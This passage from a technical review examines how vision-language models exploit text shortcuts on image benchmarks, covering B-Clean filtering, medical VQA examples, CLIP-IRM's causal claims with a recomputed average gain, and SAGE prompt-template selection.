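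Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio overstates the role of shortcuts because it counts correct guesses. For instance, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio from 71% to 57%.

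In the most extreme test, a small text-only model beat all the large multimodal models on a chest X-ray benchmark, and beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. The small model was trained on more than half a million questions from the same benchmark, so its result is weak evidence of how the large models reach their answers. The result does show that a model can score well on the benchmark without using the X-rays.

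Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess usually lowered its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and they did not identify the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, a benchmark designer who asks models to guess may miss questions that the models can answer without the image.

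Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 77% of MicroVQA. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%, so this doesn't mean that 77% of the questions are flawed. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. As with SpuriVerse, choosing questions that models get wrong lowers the models' scores. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

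### Flawed benchmarks and flawed models

A high score without images is mainly evidence about the benchmark, because a model that answers from the text when the text is sufficient has made no mistake. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a specialist examination. The question includes a head scan and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe bleeding outside the brain's outer membrane and the fifth describes a different kind of bleeding, so a doctor could pick out the fifth without the scan.

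Pokrywka and colleagues divided 286 such questions by how much they depend on the image. On the 140 that depend on it most, GPT-5.6 with reasoning switched on scored 54.3% without the image and 73.6% with it. On the others, the image raised its accuracy only from 80.8% to 84.3%. The model therefore does use images, especially on the questions that depend on them most. But its 54.3% without the image is far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the text or answer options of questions that supposedly require the image must still contain useful clues.

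A test can show that the model is at fault only if it makes the picture and the text point to different answers, or removes the picture and checks whether the model responds as if it were still there. When a model describes an X-ray it was never given, the fault is the model's, whatever the quality of the benchmark. The generated pairs in SpuriVerse also work as a test, because they are designed to differ only in the cue. Comparing answers with and without the image is weaker evidence, because it has the same limit as a unimodal baseline. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone cannot show whether a model ignored an image it received, and examines the model's internal representations instead.

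*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that if the question almost determines the answer in the training data, a model that ignores the image has nearly the lowest possible loss. More data of the same kind cannot correct this. The paper also suggests that the language part, which starts out well trained, leaves little gradient for the visual part, as in gradient starvation. In the paper's tests, the accuracy gained from the image ranged from about 1 to 77 points across ten subject areas, so one overall score can hide large differences.

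Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding could therefore be achieved without the video.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such learning by removing the 31% of training questions that GPT-5 mini could answer from text alone. A Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions scored up to 6.2 points higher than the same model trained on the full set. The improvement came from filtering the data and involved no causal model.

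### A link between CLIP and IRM

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, do use causal theory. They aim to show that a version of CLIP's training is equivalent to IRM, which looks for features on which one classifier is best in every environment. Like Daunhawer and colleagues, they assume that hidden variables produce both the image and the caption. Their proof requires these conditions:

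- Smooth, invertible functions turn the hidden variables into images and captions.
- The variables that image and caption share can be split into a class part and an environment part, and words other than the class name reflect only the environment part.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoders.

Chen and colleagues concede that prompts alone cannot confirm the split, and cite another study's measurements of CLIP's features as indirect support. Their proof is also limited because it gets from CLIP's objective to IRM's by letting the loss approach zero in every environment. A classifier with zero loss everywhere is the best one in each environment, even if ordinary ERM found it. The proof therefore does not cover cases where a shortcut lowers the training loss, as in the worked example, where the stable cue is right only 75% of the time.

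The practical method gives CLIP an extra stage of training:

1. Use a language model to extract one object and one background or style from each caption in LAION, a large web dataset.
2. Delete the background and style words from the captions. "A dog in the forest" keeps "dog" and loses "forest".
3. Optionally swap the shortened captions between images of the same class.
4. Train CLIP on these pairs and on the original ones, with its usual loss.

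The training loss contains no penalty for differences between environments. Deleting "forest" from the caption leaves the forest in the picture, so if most dogs in the data appear in forests, the encoder can still lower the loss by using the trees to match the image with "dog".

The resulting model, CLIP-IRM, averages 88.0% on five image benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 83.4% for CLIP, but the five CLIP scores it lists average 84.4%, which reduces the gain from 4.6 to 3.6 points. To see where the gain comes from, Chen and colleagues also trained a version that used the class names but did not move captions between environments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, as the baseline.

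| Benchmark | OpenCLIP | Class names only | Full CLIP-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| VLCS | 75.1 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| OfficeHome | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| NICO++ | 87.6 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| DomainNet | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Average | 84.6 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

More than half of the average gain comes from the class names, before the environments are introduced. The environment step adds 1.6 points, half of which comes from NICO++. Even this gain is hard to attribute to invariance, because Chen and colleagues matched the object names to the test benchmarks' classes and started the list of environments from the benchmarks' own styles, such as "sketch" and "clipart". The extra training may simply have taught CLIP the benchmarks' vocabulary.

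When they raised the share of edited data from 0% to 100%, accuracy on VLCS rose from 75.1% to 83.3%. But the 0% scores are identical to those of the original OpenCLIP, so the comparison does not appear to include a model given the same amount of extra training on unedited captions. Unlike Waterbirds, the five benchmarks also do not reverse a known shortcut. IRM itself, trained on these benchmarks in the usual way, averaged 71.6%, compared with 71.8% for ERM. The results support training on cleaner, class-centred captions, but do not show that a causal part of the representation produces the gain.

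Son and colleagues found that forcing CLIP's whole encoder to ignore differences in style made it perform worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, which is a reason to be careful with invariance in pretrained models. They suggest that this makes the model forget useful details. Their own method, CLIP-DCA, teaches the encoder to recognise styles and makes only the final classification step independent of them. It clearly beat other fine-tuning methods on datasets very different from ImageNet, and did about as well on more similar ones. The method also trains on 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, which could improve results even without separating style from classification.

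### Choosing better label texts

Changing the label texts is a much easier way to adjust CLIP's predictions. "A photo of a waterbird" and "a picture of a waterbird" have slightly different vectors, so the same image can receive different labels under the two wordings. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches a set of templates and chooses the ones that separate the classes most. It leaves CLIP unchanged and doesn't require anyone to name the surface cue or label examples. On four datasets and five versions of CLIP, SAGE outperformed earlier zero-shot methods, and Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on the worst-performing groups.

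Their theoretical analysis concerns how spurious features affect zero-shot classification, but the selection rule does not identify causal features. A template can separate "waterbird" from "landbird" by emphasising either the bird's shape or the water and land. Better worst-group accuracy suggests that, on these datasets, the chosen wording often reduces the background's influence. To show that the object itself drives the improvement, one would have to change the background behind the same bird and check that CLIP's prediction stays the same.
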